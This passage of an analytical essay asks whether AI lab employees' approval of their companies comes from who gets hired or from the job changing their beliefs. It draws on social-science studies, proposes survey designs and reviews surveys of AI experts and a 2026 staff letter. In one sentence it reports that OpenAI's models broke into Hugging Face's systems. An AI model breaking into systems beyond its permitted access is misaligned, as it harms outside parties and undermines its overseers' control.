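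Several economists and bloggers objected to Bauman's interpretation of the study rather than its numbers. The Big Questions' *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011) compared the result to finding that chemistry students are unusually unwilling to invest in kits for turning lead into gold, implying that people who have learned something may have good reasons to stop giving to a cause. Overcoming Bias complained that Bauman never argued that economics classes teach anything false. If the classes taught students something true about what these organisations achieve, the change was evidence-driven, but we can't determine that from the donation records.

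### Factory workers who became foremen

Getting promoted is more like joining an AI company than taking a lecture course is, because it brings new pay, colleagues and information at once. In 1951, Seymour Lieberman surveyed more than 2,000 workers at a unionised appliance manufacturer in the American Midwest. Over the following months, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards, who represent workers in disputes with management. Lieberman surveyed both groups again in late 1952, along with workers who had kept their old jobs and had similar backgrounds and attitudes in the original survey.

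In *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956), Lieberman reported that workers who became foremen had become more favourable to management and more critical of the union than workers who kept their old roles. Those who became union stewards had moved towards the union, though by less. Selection alone can't easily explain these shifts, because Lieberman compared the same people before and after they changed roles.

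Then the economy weakened, and the company needed fewer foremen. By 1954, 8 of the 23 were back on the shop floor and 12 were still foremen. Many of the stewards had also returned to ordinary work, since stewards were elected. Those who were still foremen kept their new attitudes, while those who had gone back to the shop floor mostly returned to something like their old ones. The former stewards' attitudes reverted less clearly, perhaps because they hadn't changed much to begin with.

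The reversal gives some indication of what caused the change. Someone who learned as a foreman that management's decisions were more reasonable than they looked from the shop floor would still know that after a demotion, so if evidence had caused most of the change, it should have lasted. It mostly faded, which suggests that the foreman's pay, status and colleagues had more to do with it. But resentment at being demoted could also explain the reversal, since a resentful worker may discount what they know.

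Eight people is a very small group, and management chose which foremen to demote. If it kept the most loyal, the difference between the two groups in 1954 is partly selection. Selection wouldn't explain why the demoted foremen had become more favourable to management in 1952 and less so two years later, but it makes it harder to say how much of the later drop came from losing the job.

### When a choice only looks like a change of mind

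Psychologists who study cognitive dissonance spent decades measuring belief change by asking people the same question before and after a decision, until someone noticed a serious problem with the method. In the usual experiment, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank everything again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down. Psychologists call the sum of these movements "spread", and they used to treat it as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

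In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that spread can appear even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people rank a Monet 7th and a Chagall 9th. Of these, 75 prefer the Monet, while the other 25 prefer the Chagall but ranked the prints carelessly. Everyone then chooses the print they prefer. When they rank the prints again, more carefully, the 75 keep their rankings and the 25 swap the two prints. For those 25, the chosen print rises two places and the rejected print falls two, for a spread of 4.

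Average spread = (25 × 4 + 75 × 0) ÷ 100 = 1 place

None of the 100 people's tastes have changed. Their choices just revealed preferences that the first ranking had recorded badly. Some researchers added a comparison group who ranked the items twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem, because the researchers usually dropped anyone who chose the item they had ranked lower. The group that chose therefore lost people whose rankings were likely to move the other way, while similar people stayed in the comparison group.

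Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when people made a choice. University of Chicago students ranked 15 art prints twice. Between the two rankings, half the students chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th. The other half made that choice after the second ranking.

| | Average spread, choice before second ranking | Average spread, choice after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
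| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The students who chose afterwards can't have been justifying a choice they hadn't made and didn't know they would face, yet the print they went on to choose also moved up. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, students knew they would get the print they chose, which gave them more reason to talk themselves into liking it. The difference was larger but fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

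Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, but recovered a more limited version. They also pointed out that spread had appeared in experiments where people chose blindly, so their choices couldn't have revealed any preference. This makes it less likely that the artefact explains everything. The older experiments remain in doubt, though, because the finding that students who chose afterwards showed spread doesn't depend on the proof.

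Psychologists responded by redesigning the experiment. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. So choosing seems to change preferences, though by less than the original experiments suggested.

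The effect may not appear everywhere. *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, another paper from 2021, reported a large, preregistered online experiment on choices involving risk and found no support for the idea that merely choosing changes preferences. One possible reason is that talking yourself into liking a gamble when you can see the odds and the prizes is harder than finding something new to like about a painting. Judging an AI company's effect on the world seems more like judging a painting, because people can give more weight to whichever considerations suit them.

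An effect of 0.40 standard deviations is also fairly modest. If candidates' estimates of the chance that a company is net positive had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect would be 8 points, much less than the rise from 35% to 81% in the invented example of Ines. Accepting a job is a much bigger commitment than choosing a poster, so the effect could be larger, but we can't estimate how much larger from choices between art prints.

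The artefact matters at least as much for lab staff. Suppose a researcher asks candidates early on whether an AI company is net positive, and many answer quickly, with little thought. Some who say 50% would say 65% if they thought about it more, and others would say 35%. Those who would say 65% are more likely to join. A year later, the company's staff will report higher estimates than they did as candidates, and it will look as though the job persuaded them. The less thought people put into their first answer, the larger this false change will be. The artefact could also explain some of the rise in ratings that Vroom, Lawler and their colleagues found after people chose an employer.

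Lieberman's study has a milder version of the same problem. The workers in the comparison group had given answers similar to the future foremen's in 1951, but people with different attitudes can give similar answers. If management could tell which workers were on its side, the future foremen may have been more favourable to it than their answers suggested, and a second survey would have shown some of this even without a promotion. This artefact is a less plausible explanation for why the demoted foremen changed back.

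Chen and Risen made a related point about experiments in which people who go through a severe initiation to join a group end up liking it more than people who have an easy one. These experiments are evidence of belief change only because everyone agrees to go through with the initiation. If a quarter of people had refused the severe version, those who remained would have been keener on the group from the start. Applicants to AI companies do drop out of demanding interviews, so enthusiasm among those who get through can't show that the process caused it.

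### From students and foremen to lab staff

The Zurich study is the best evidence here that selection can explain most of a difference between groups, but it is weak evidence about how much pay and immersion change people. Zurich's students heard lectures for a few years and had nothing to gain from agreeing with them, so the lack of much change among them doesn't make it unlikely that Ines's colleagues and shares have changed her mind. The foremen's situation was closer to hers because they had a new position to protect and new people to get along with, and their attitudes changed. But a factory foreman in 1952 stood to gain far less than an early Anthropic employee has gained.

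The kind of question people are asked also matters. Espín and colleagues surveyed more than 500 students and found that economics students described themselves as more self-interested than other students did from the first year onwards. But only senior economics students were more likely than others to think that people would be unwilling to work if unemployment benefits rose. The researchers interpreted this as selection in what students want and indoctrination in what they believe about other people. The study compared different students in each year, so dropouts could explain some of the difference between first-years and seniors. Still, the results suggest that opinions about how the world works may be easier to change than basic motives.

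A person's view of whether an AI company is net positive depends heavily on opinions of that kind, such as how quickly rivals would catch up if it closed, or how hard advanced systems will be to control. Ines could keep the same values for three years and still change her answer because her colleagues had changed her mind about the rivals. A company that selects people for their concern about safety therefore has less protection against belief change than it might think. Its staff may care about safety as much as ever while becoming steadily more confident that their employer is the right company to provide it.

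Bauman and Rose's results also suggest that change might be concentrated among people who didn't join for the mission. Anthropic's early employees probably already had firm views when they joined, like the economics majors, while many of its recent hires may be more like the non-majors. We therefore couldn't infer much about the current workforce from a finding that the early staff had hardly changed their minds.

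The foremen's reversal would be harder to reproduce among people who leave Anthropic. A demoted foreman immediately lost the job's pay and status and went back to working alongside his old colleagues. Someone who leaves Anthropic can keep shares in the company, stay friends with people who work there and take a similar job at a rival. If they still approve of Anthropic two years later, the evidence that convinced them may have been good, or most of the influences on them may still be there.

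## How the two could be told apart among lab staff

Suppose 40% of a frontier AI company's candidate pool approves of the company. It hires 100 people, of whom 70 approve and 30 have doubts. Over the next two years, 10 of the doubters come to approve and 2 of the approvers become doubters. Then 20 people leave: 12 doubters, including the 2 who used to approve, and 8 people who approved throughout.

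| | Approve | Doubt | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | – | – | 40% |
| The 100 joiners at entry | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| The same 100 after two years | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| The 80 who stay | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |

Approval among the staff is now 47.5 points higher than in the candidate pool, and each step in the table accounts for part of the gap:

47.5 points = 30 (entry) + 8 (belief change) + 9.5 (leaving)

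A researcher studying a real company would probably start with only the last row. The quickest way to look for belief change would be to survey the current staff once and compare new recruits with people who have been there for two years. If this year's recruits resemble the earlier ones, 70% of newcomers and 87.5% of veterans will approve. The job will appear to have raised approval by 17.5 points, more than twice the true figure, because the gap also includes the effect of departures. If the company has started recruiting people with weaker views and only 50% of newcomers approve, the apparent effect will be even larger, at 37.5 points.

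Surveying the same people twice is better, but only if the researcher also tracks those who leave. Of the 80 who stayed, 60 approved at entry and 70 approve now, so a panel of stayers would show approval rising from 75% to 87.5%, or 12.5 points. It would also omit the only two people who turned against the company, so nobody would appear to have done so.

The 12.5-point figure is correct as a measure of how much opinion rose among the people who stayed. If we counted the leavers by what they believed when they joined, we could divide the same gap into 30 points from entry, 5 from leaving and 12.5 from change. But measuring how the job affects the beliefs of everyone who takes it requires the 8-point figure, because that one includes the people whom the job put off.

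### Following people from before the offer

The most informative study would survey the same people repeatedly, starting before the company makes an offer and continuing after they leave. If selection explains staff approval, future joiners should already approve more than other candidates in the first survey, and their answers should then stay roughly the same. If the job changes beliefs, their answers should change after they join.

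A panel that began on the first day of work would measure the 8 points correctly but might get the 30 wrong, because recruiters had already changed the minds of people like Ines. Nobody knows in advance who will be hired, so to start earlier, researchers would have to survey a large group from which the companies often recruit, such as doctoral students in machine learning, and wait to see who joined.

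The number of joiners they need is not large. When people answer a yes-or-no question twice, only those who switch their answer reveal any change, so the required number depends on how many switch in each direction. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for comparing paired answers, uses this formula, with the usual values filled in:

n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²)]² ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who switch either way and d is the net change. In the invented cohort, 10% convert and 2% lapse, so p is 0.12, d is 0.08 and n is about 145. That many joiners would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If people switched half as often, it would need about 290.

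A study of 145 joiners could detect an 8-point rise but not measure it precisely. The margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, so the true effect could be as small as 2.5 points or as large as 13.5, which is more than the effect of leaving. If only one in ten of the people first surveyed went on to join a lab, the researchers would have to start with 1,450. Anthropic alone has been hiring fast enough to supply 145 joiners. It would be harder to survey them before they are recruited, and to persuade them to keep answering after they leave, when they may have signed agreements limiting what they can say.

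Careless answers in the first survey could create a false change as large as the real one. Suppose 80 of 100 joiners approve of the company throughout, but 15% of people misreport their view in the first survey. That survey will record 71 approving (68 of the 80 believers and 3 of the 20 doubters). Two years later, everyone has discussed the question many times and answers accurately, so the survey records 80. This 9-point rise is larger than the real one in the cohort.

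The researchers could check for this by asking candidates the same question twice before the offer, a few weeks apart. If 15% of answers were slips, about a quarter of candidates would contradict themselves:

2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%

They could then work out how much of the later rise to discount. This assumes that nobody really changed their mind in those few weeks, which is more plausible if the weeks come before a recruiter's call than after it.

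### People who declined, and people who nearly got in

People who turned down a job offer are a useful comparison group because they passed the same screening as those who accepted. If selection explains the difference in beliefs between the two groups, that difference should exist before they decide and stay about the same size afterwards. If the job changes beliefs, the difference should grow after the joiners start work.

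Matching each joiner with a decliner who gave the same answer beforehand would recreate the problem that Chen and Risen found in the experiments with art prints, because the joiner probably thought a little better of the company all along.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated this problem with people whose true preferences never changed. More random error in the first rating generally made the false effect larger, while more error in the second tended to hide it. When people chose between two attractive items, most of the effect came from a fall in their rating of the rejected one. A candidate with offers from two labs they admire may therefore seem to think less of the lab they rejected, as dissonance theory predicts, even though their opinion of it hasn't changed.

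Izuma and Murayama also pooled four studies that had dealt with the problem and found that choosing had an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. That is lower than the later estimate from Enisman and colleagues, but both are well below the 0.61 in an earlier review of older studies.

Surveying candidates twice before they decide would also help. Any change between their first and second answers can't come from a decision they haven't made yet, so researchers can subtract it from the change that follows the decision. They would need to measure both changes over similar lengths of time. Izuma and Murayama discuss an experiment that looked for effects of a choice three years after people made it, but in which people also made the comparison choices three years after the start. By then people may have been choosing more or less carefully than at the start, which makes the comparison hard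 to interpret.

Decliners can change their minds too. Refusing a lot of money gives them a reason to think worse of the company, and many will be working for a rival. A widening gap between the groups could therefore come entirely from decliners, so researchers should compare each group with its own earlier answers as well as with the other group.

A better comparison is possible when an organisation scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff. Applicants who just pass are much like those who just fail, so if their beliefs differ a few years later, getting in is probably the cause. Researchers have used this method to study Teach For America, a programme that places graduates as teachers in low-income schools. *How Teach For America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2022) compares survey answers from finalists for the 2007–15 cohorts on either side of the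 cutoff. According to the Niskanen Center, which interviewed Mo about the research, Mo and Conn also found that those who barely got in had less racial resentment than those who barely missed, and a stronger sense that inequality is structural.

*The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) used the same cutoff and found that taking part in Teach For America made people more racially tolerant and more optimistic about the prospects of poor children. The program presumably attracts people who already care about these things, but selection can't explain a difference between applicants with nearly identical scores. This is good evidence that a job can change beliefs even among people who chose it for idealistic reasons. It is less clear whether the change came from evidence or from colleagues, since two years in a classroom gives teachers both a lot of evidence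 about poor children and colleagues who share an outlook.

An AI company that scored its finalists could run the same test, but it would need far more people than a panel does. To detect a difference between 70% and 78% approval in two separate groups, a study needs about 470 people in each, and all of them would have to be near the cutoff. Some of those who got offers would also refuse. If 75% of the people just above the line joined and approval there was 6 points higher than just below it, the effect on those who joined would be 8 points:

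Effect of joining = 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 points

Resentment is a bigger worry in a study of AI labs than it was in the study of Teach For America. People who narrowly missed a teaching place had little reason to change their views about race, but people whom Anthropic has just rejected might easily think worse of Anthropic. It would help to ask them about other labs too, and to look at candidates who lost a place because the company cancelled the role, though they might be annoyed too.

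### What people wrote before they joined

Most outsiders can't run a panel, but they can read the blog posts, forum comments and theses that many people in AI wrote before they worked at a lab. Because this writing is dated, it shows what people said before joining without relying on anyone's memory. If selection explains staff approval, future employees' early writing should already favour the company, or the idea that careful people ought to build powerful AI. If belief change explains it, their early writing should look more like that of similar people who never joined.

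The comparison with people who never joined is needed because opinion across the whole field can shift. Suppose a group of future employees were mostly doubtful in 2021 and mostly approving by 2026. If most other people writing on the same forums had moved just as far, this would be weak evidence that working at a lab changed the employees' views.

People who write publicly about AI risk are unusual, so a study of them may reveal little about engineers who never posted anything, and even less about sales staff. Their old writing also seldom shows whether they thought a particular company makes things better, because someone can argue that advanced AI is dangerous without having an opinion on that. Silence is hard to interpret too, since a person hoping to be hired has a reason not to publish criticism and may delete what they wrote earlier.

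The company may have changed too. An employee who approved of Anthropic in 2021 was judging a small group of researchers with no product, and the same employee today is judging a listed company with thousands of staff. If they still approve, the job may be the reason, even though it looks like selection, because someone without a job there might have reconsidered by now. A dated record can show that a person's answer stayed the same, but not that it would have done so without the job.

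Readers also tend to find what they expect in an old post. Researchers could reduce this bias by removing names and dates, mixing in posts by people who never joined, and having several people independently rate how favourable each post is. If the raters often disagree, the posts are probably too vague to serve as a baseline.

### People who move between labs

A person who changes employers stays the same in most other ways, which makes it easier to see the employer's effect. Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, applied this idea to party politics. They combined American voter records with online résumés to follow 34.5 million people, and found that a Democrat's or Republican's coworker is 10% more likely to share their party than expected from the local mix of voters. They then used the timing of job moves to find out whether workplaces were changing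 people's politics or people were choosing workplaces that suited them. The abstract reports that uncommitted workers adopt the politics of their workplace.

That finding matters for AI companies that hire many people without strong views about AI. But party politics is usually incidental to a job, whereas employees who approve of their AI company are partly approving of their own work. We can't infer from Chinoy and Koenen's result how much stronger this makes the effect.

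Researchers could ask lab staff to rate both their old and new employers, starting well before they move. If someone leaves OpenAI for Anthropic because they have come to prefer Anthropic, their ratings should shift before the move. If working at Anthropic changes their mind, most of the shift should come afterwards. The two explanations are easy to confuse when surveys are a year apart, because a person might become disillusioned in March, leave in June and answer the next survey in December.

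It would be especially informative to compare people who move from OpenAI to Anthropic with people who move the other way, because after two years both groups would have seen the inside of both companies. If experience mostly gives people evidence, the two groups should move towards the same opinion about which company is better for the world. If pay and colleagues matter more, each group should tend to favour the company it works for now.

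Many more people move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, so an average over all movers would mostly describe that group. The few who move from Anthropic to OpenAI may also be unusual. Movers often keep shares in the company they left, which could preserve some of their old loyalty and make the new job's influence look smaller than it is.

Researchers can't learn much about what two frontier labs have in common by studying people who move between them. If staff at both companies come to think that building frontier AI is acceptable as long as careful people do it, someone who moves between them could hold that belief both before and after the move. Researchers would also have to follow people who join the labs from universities or leave them for jobs elsewhere.

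### What leavers think later

Lieberman's demoted foremen mostly lost their new attitudes. A similar reversal among people who leave AI labs would suggest that pay, status or colleagues had sustained their approval. Approval that lasted could have come from evidence, or people could have held it before they joined.

Telling selection from belief change requires a record of what employees thought when they joined, as well as their opinions when they leave. In the invented cohort, 12 of the 20 leavers doubt the company, and 10 of those 12 doubted it from the start. A journalist who interviewed all the leavers without that record might conclude that working there disillusions people.

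The leavers in this cohort also couldn't show whether a conversion lasts, because all ten converts stayed. This may be fairly common, since people who have just come to approve of their employer have less reason than most to quit. Researchers would have to wait until enough converts had left for other reasons, such as moving abroad with a partner or losing their job in a reorganisation. People who resign in protest are worse test cases, because their opinion changed before they left and may have hardened as they justified leaving.

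Some of a lab's financial and social influences can continue after an employee leaves, so it would also help to compare former employees who sell their shares and move to unrelated work in another city, such as university teaching, with those who keep their shares, still see their old team and join a rival lab. If approval fades only in the first group, incentives or immersion are likely causes. But people who have started to doubt the company may be quicker to sell their shares and make new friends, so the surveys would have to begin before they did either.

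### Comparing people with different amounts of equity

Simply comparing approval among large and small shareholders won't show whether their shares affect it, because large shareholders usually joined earlier, when the company was recruiting different kinds of people.

A jump in the share price could provide a fairer comparison. A company might give two engineers shares worth $400,000 each, hiring one just before a funding round that doubles the price and the other just after. They would do the same work and have almost the same length of service, but after the round the first would own $800,000 of stock and the second $400,000. With enough such pairs, a lasting difference in approval between the earlier and later recruits would be hard to explain by selection, though news of the higher price might attract people who care more about money.

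The closest existing evidence comes from Google in September 2006, when it was mainly a search company. Google emailed its staff a 98-question satisfaction survey in daily waves over three weeks, so people answered on days with different share price movements. In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that staff with larger grants of shares and options were more satisfied on days when the shares rose. The strength of this pattern varied across aspects of satisfaction, which included satisfaction with the integrity of management, probably the nearest the survey came to a moral judgment. A rising price seems to have made staff with smaller than average grants less satisfied.

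For someone with an average grant, an unusually good day on the stock market raised satisfaction by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Across the behaviours Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, the effects of share-price movements disappeared within a day or two. This looks more like a change of mood than of belief. Still, it gives researchers a reason to spread a survey over several weeks, because employees with large shareholdings might give unusually favourable answers to one sent the morning after a record share price.

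Google didn't give out the grants at random, and the employees who received large ones may already have been more excitable. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge this possibility but offer some evidence against it. Large holders reacted more strongly to Google's own shares but not to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test gave no sign that they were more prone to mood swings. A study of AI staff could run the same two checks.

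A company's stock market listing offers another way to test this, because it sets dates on which employees may sell shares. Doubters may sell first, so researchers should compare staff by how much they were allowed to sell on a given date, not by how much they sold. But many sellers will still expect more shares the next year, so even a comparison free of this bias would underestimate the effect of the whole stake.

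### Asking people what they used to think

Asking employees whether they have changed their minds since joining would be much cheaper but unreliable, because people who have changed their minds often don't know it.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked several hundred American psychology students at the start of a semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited back 128 who had a clear opinion either way. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided article, reported their current belief and then tried to recall their original answer. The figures below are for students whose article contradicted their belief, on a scale from 1 (the strongest form of their original view) to 9 (the strongest form of the opposite view).

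| | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In the first experiment, students moved by 1.79 points on average but remembered moving by only 0.44, about a quarter as far. The second experiment, with 117 new students, gave almost the same fraction. If Ines remembered only a quarter of her rise from 35% to 81%, she would recall starting at about 70% and would sincerely say she had approved all along.

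That calculation is only an illustration. The students had weakly held opinions on a subject few of them had needed to think about. Wolfe and Williams had also chosen people with fairly extreme first answers, and some of them would have answered more moderately the second time anyway. In the first experiment, even students who read an article they agreed with became slightly more moderate. But this tendency doesn't explain why students' memories of their earlier opinions were so close to their current ones.

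Wolfe and Williams describe an older experiment that is closer to life at a company. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman put high-school students into small discussion groups with others who shared their opinion on bussing pupils to integrate schools. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position and later remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been. At an AI company, most of the group would argue for the company's side, and the discussion would last for years.

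Memories of work have the same problem. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* compared home workers' original ratings of their productivity and stress with their later recollections of those ratings. When a worker's rating had changed, the recollection was usually closer to the current rating than to the original.

People can misremember their old opinions in either direction, so researchers can't fix this by assuming that everyone underestimates how far they have moved. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that after the 2024 American presidential election, Harris voters remembered having been more optimistic than they were, and Trump voters remembered having been more pessimistic. Both errors made the result seem more surprising. The psychologist Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people reconstruct their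 old opinions from their present ones and a theory about whether they are likely to have changed. An employee who thinks of herself as consistent would then underestimate how much she had moved. An employee who likes to say she was a sceptic until she saw the company from the inside might exaggerate her old doubts, and someone who left disillusioned might exaggerate their former faith.

If most employees say they approved of the company before they joined, this is only weak evidence of selection. Old emails, application essays and conversations with friends are better evidence. People may remember concrete events, such as which other offers they considered, more reliably than how confident they once felt.

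### Whether evidence or incentives changed their minds

If a good panel finds the 8 points, it would show that the job changes beliefs, but not whether the ten converts learned something true about the company or just got used to it. To find out, researchers could ask staff to predict events with clear outcomes and then check the predictions.

Between 2005 and 2007, Google ran internal prediction markets in which employees bet for prizes on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed about 70,000 trades by 1,465 employees. The markets were too optimistic about Google, mainly about whether projects would meet their deadlines. New hires traded more optimistically than other staff, perhaps because most had come straight from university and mistook the company's targets for forecasts. More experienced traders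 tended to bet against the markets' errors, and the optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period.

Selection and learning may both have contributed to the improvement. New hires seem to have arrived with too much faith in the company and lost some of it, which is the opposite of what immersion predicts. But traders who did badly were also more likely to stop trading, so part of the improvement came from a change in who was trading.

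People working on a project, and their friends, were also more likely to bet on its success, either because they believed in it or because they wanted managers to think it was going well. On a day when Google's shares rose by 2%, the prediction markets priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. This effect faded within days, but it should have lasted if real news about the company had caused it.

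*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. Neighbours might have been sharing useful information or catching each other's enthusiasm. Comparing their bets with the results can help to tell which, since useful information should make the bets more accurate.

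Staff at an AI company could make forecasts about its safety record in the same way. If the company makes 20 dated safety commitments and meets 10 on time, employees who gave each one a 70% chance on average were too optimistic by 20 points, and well-informed outsiders who said 55% were too optimistic by 5. With only 20 commitments, luck could easily have changed the number met to 8 or 12. With more, researchers could look at which employees make which errors. If employees are learning, those who have been there longer should be more accurate. If their stake in the company is distorting their judgment, their errors should favour the company, and among people with similar experience, those who own more shares should err further in its favour.

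Employees who forecast well could still be biased about whether their company is net positive. Google's employees found out within months whether a project was late, but nobody gets that kind of correction about a company's overall effect. Staff could become very accurate about deadlines while their judgment of the company grew steadily worse. They could also agree with outsiders on every forecast but weigh the risks and benefits differently.

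Another experiment could test how staff judge evidence. Researchers would write a short account of a company breaking a safety promise, then tell half the employees, chosen at random, that it happened at their own company and the other half that it happened at a rival. Afterwards they would tell everyone that the account was invented. If employees excuse their own company more readily, either loyalty is affecting how they read the facts, or they know something about the two companies that justifies the difference. Asking outsiders to judge the same accounts would help to distinguish these explanations. It would also help to ask recruits before they start and again two years later, since a double standard they already had when they were hired can't have come from the job.

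The most direct test would be to show people without a stake in the company what its employees have seen. A company could let outside safety testers read confidential results and internal reports, and researchers could record the testers' opinions before and after. If the testers' opinions move about as far as those of new employees who read the same material, the material probably persuaded the employees. If only the employees become more approving, their pay and colleagues are likelier causes. The testers couldn't depend on the company for their next contract, or they would have their own incentive to approve.

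## What the public record on lab staff shows

No public survey seems to have asked staff at named AI companies whether their employer is net positive, so nobody can say what share of them think it is. The closest surveys ask about AI risk in general and include very few people at frontier companies. Most of the other evidence comes from people who chose to speak publicly, often when joining or leaving.

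### Surveys of AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts, nine of whom worked at a frontier AI company, to rate 24 risks from AI. The study reports answers only in aggregate, but separate results for the nine wouldn't tell us much about frontier staff in general. If seven of the nine agreed with a statement, the true figure among frontier staff could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Even that range assumes a random sample, and many of the experts came through referrals or put themselves forward.

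The study asked the same people the same questions in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. But it used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can then revise their own. If someone's answers changed, the other experts are a more likely cause than the person's employer. The first round could still serve as a baseline. About 100 of the participants worked at universities, and some will presumably join AI companies. Saeri and colleagues suggest following experts' judgments over a longer period, which would let researchers compare people's answers before and after such a move.

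*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared people by type of job. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. The table shows average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
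| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

"Industry" covers engineers and researchers at any company. Field reports that they made up 16.3% of respondents, and the averages in the industry column are all consistent with a group of 14 people. In a group that small, the slight gap between industry and academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated could easily be due to chance. The safety researchers stand out, but their averages are consistent with a group of seven, and most of those in the sample came from one Cambridge fellowship, which people presumably apply to because they are already worried.

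Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, and concluded that better communication should start with those concepts. That may be right, but the survey doesn't show that learning about the risk makes people worry, because people who already think the risk is silly have little reason to read about it.

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Those working in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. That belief is convenient for them, but they didn't always take the convenient side. Among industry researchers, 43% thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work, compared with 47% of academics, which was not a significant difference.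 If working for a company simply shifted people's opinions towards its interests, you would expect a larger gap on a rule that could cost AI companies a lot of money.

Most of these firms probably weren't frontier labs, though, and many may never have trained a model on scraped text. Respondents also answered only once, so the survey can't show whether firms attracted researchers who already thought the public was too worried or persuaded researchers of this after they joined.

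For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests aren't a sample of lab staff, but if staff disagree in the same way, working at a lab could change their judgment of AI without changing their values, much as Espín's results suggested.

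### The letter on pacing AI

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, is the closest thing to a count of opinion at named companies. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. A day later, the blogger thezvi reported 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reproduced Andrew Trask's tally, which divided the signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn.

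| Company | Share signing | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's. Selection could explain this, since Anthropic recruited many of its early staff from the AI safety community. But staff could also have become worried after working with worried colleagues for a few years, and some may have followed their leaders. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, so staff didn't have to defy their employers to support it.

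The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily disagree with it. Some may never have seen it, and thezvi thinks the organisers focused on senior people.

Employees could also sign the letter whatever they thought of their employer, whether they saw it as the best hope for a safe outcome or thought it should never have existed. The letter calls for preparation but not for a slowdown now, which let people with very different opinions support it. One signatory from OpenAI, viemccoy, opposes stopping AI development, while another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, complained that the wording was too soft.

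A few signatories did describe a change of mind. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now "kind of" wishes it were harder. viemccoy wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. thezvi, who doesn't work at a lab, also became more worried after that incident, and suggested that OpenAI might need to halt and fix its alignment problems. When people inside and outside the labs change their views in the same direction after the same event, evidence is a likely cause. However, Penington didn't mention the incident, and neither signatory said that OpenAI had become net negative.

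Worry may increase with seniority. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, who works at Anthropic but was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior staff usually own more shares and have spent longer among colleagues, so if these made people complacent about risk, we might expect senior staff to worry less. But senior staff also tend to have joined earlier, when companies like Anthropic were hiring mostly from circles that were worried about AI, and they may know more. Employees who worry about AI may also still approve of their employer.

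### What Carlsmith wrote before he started

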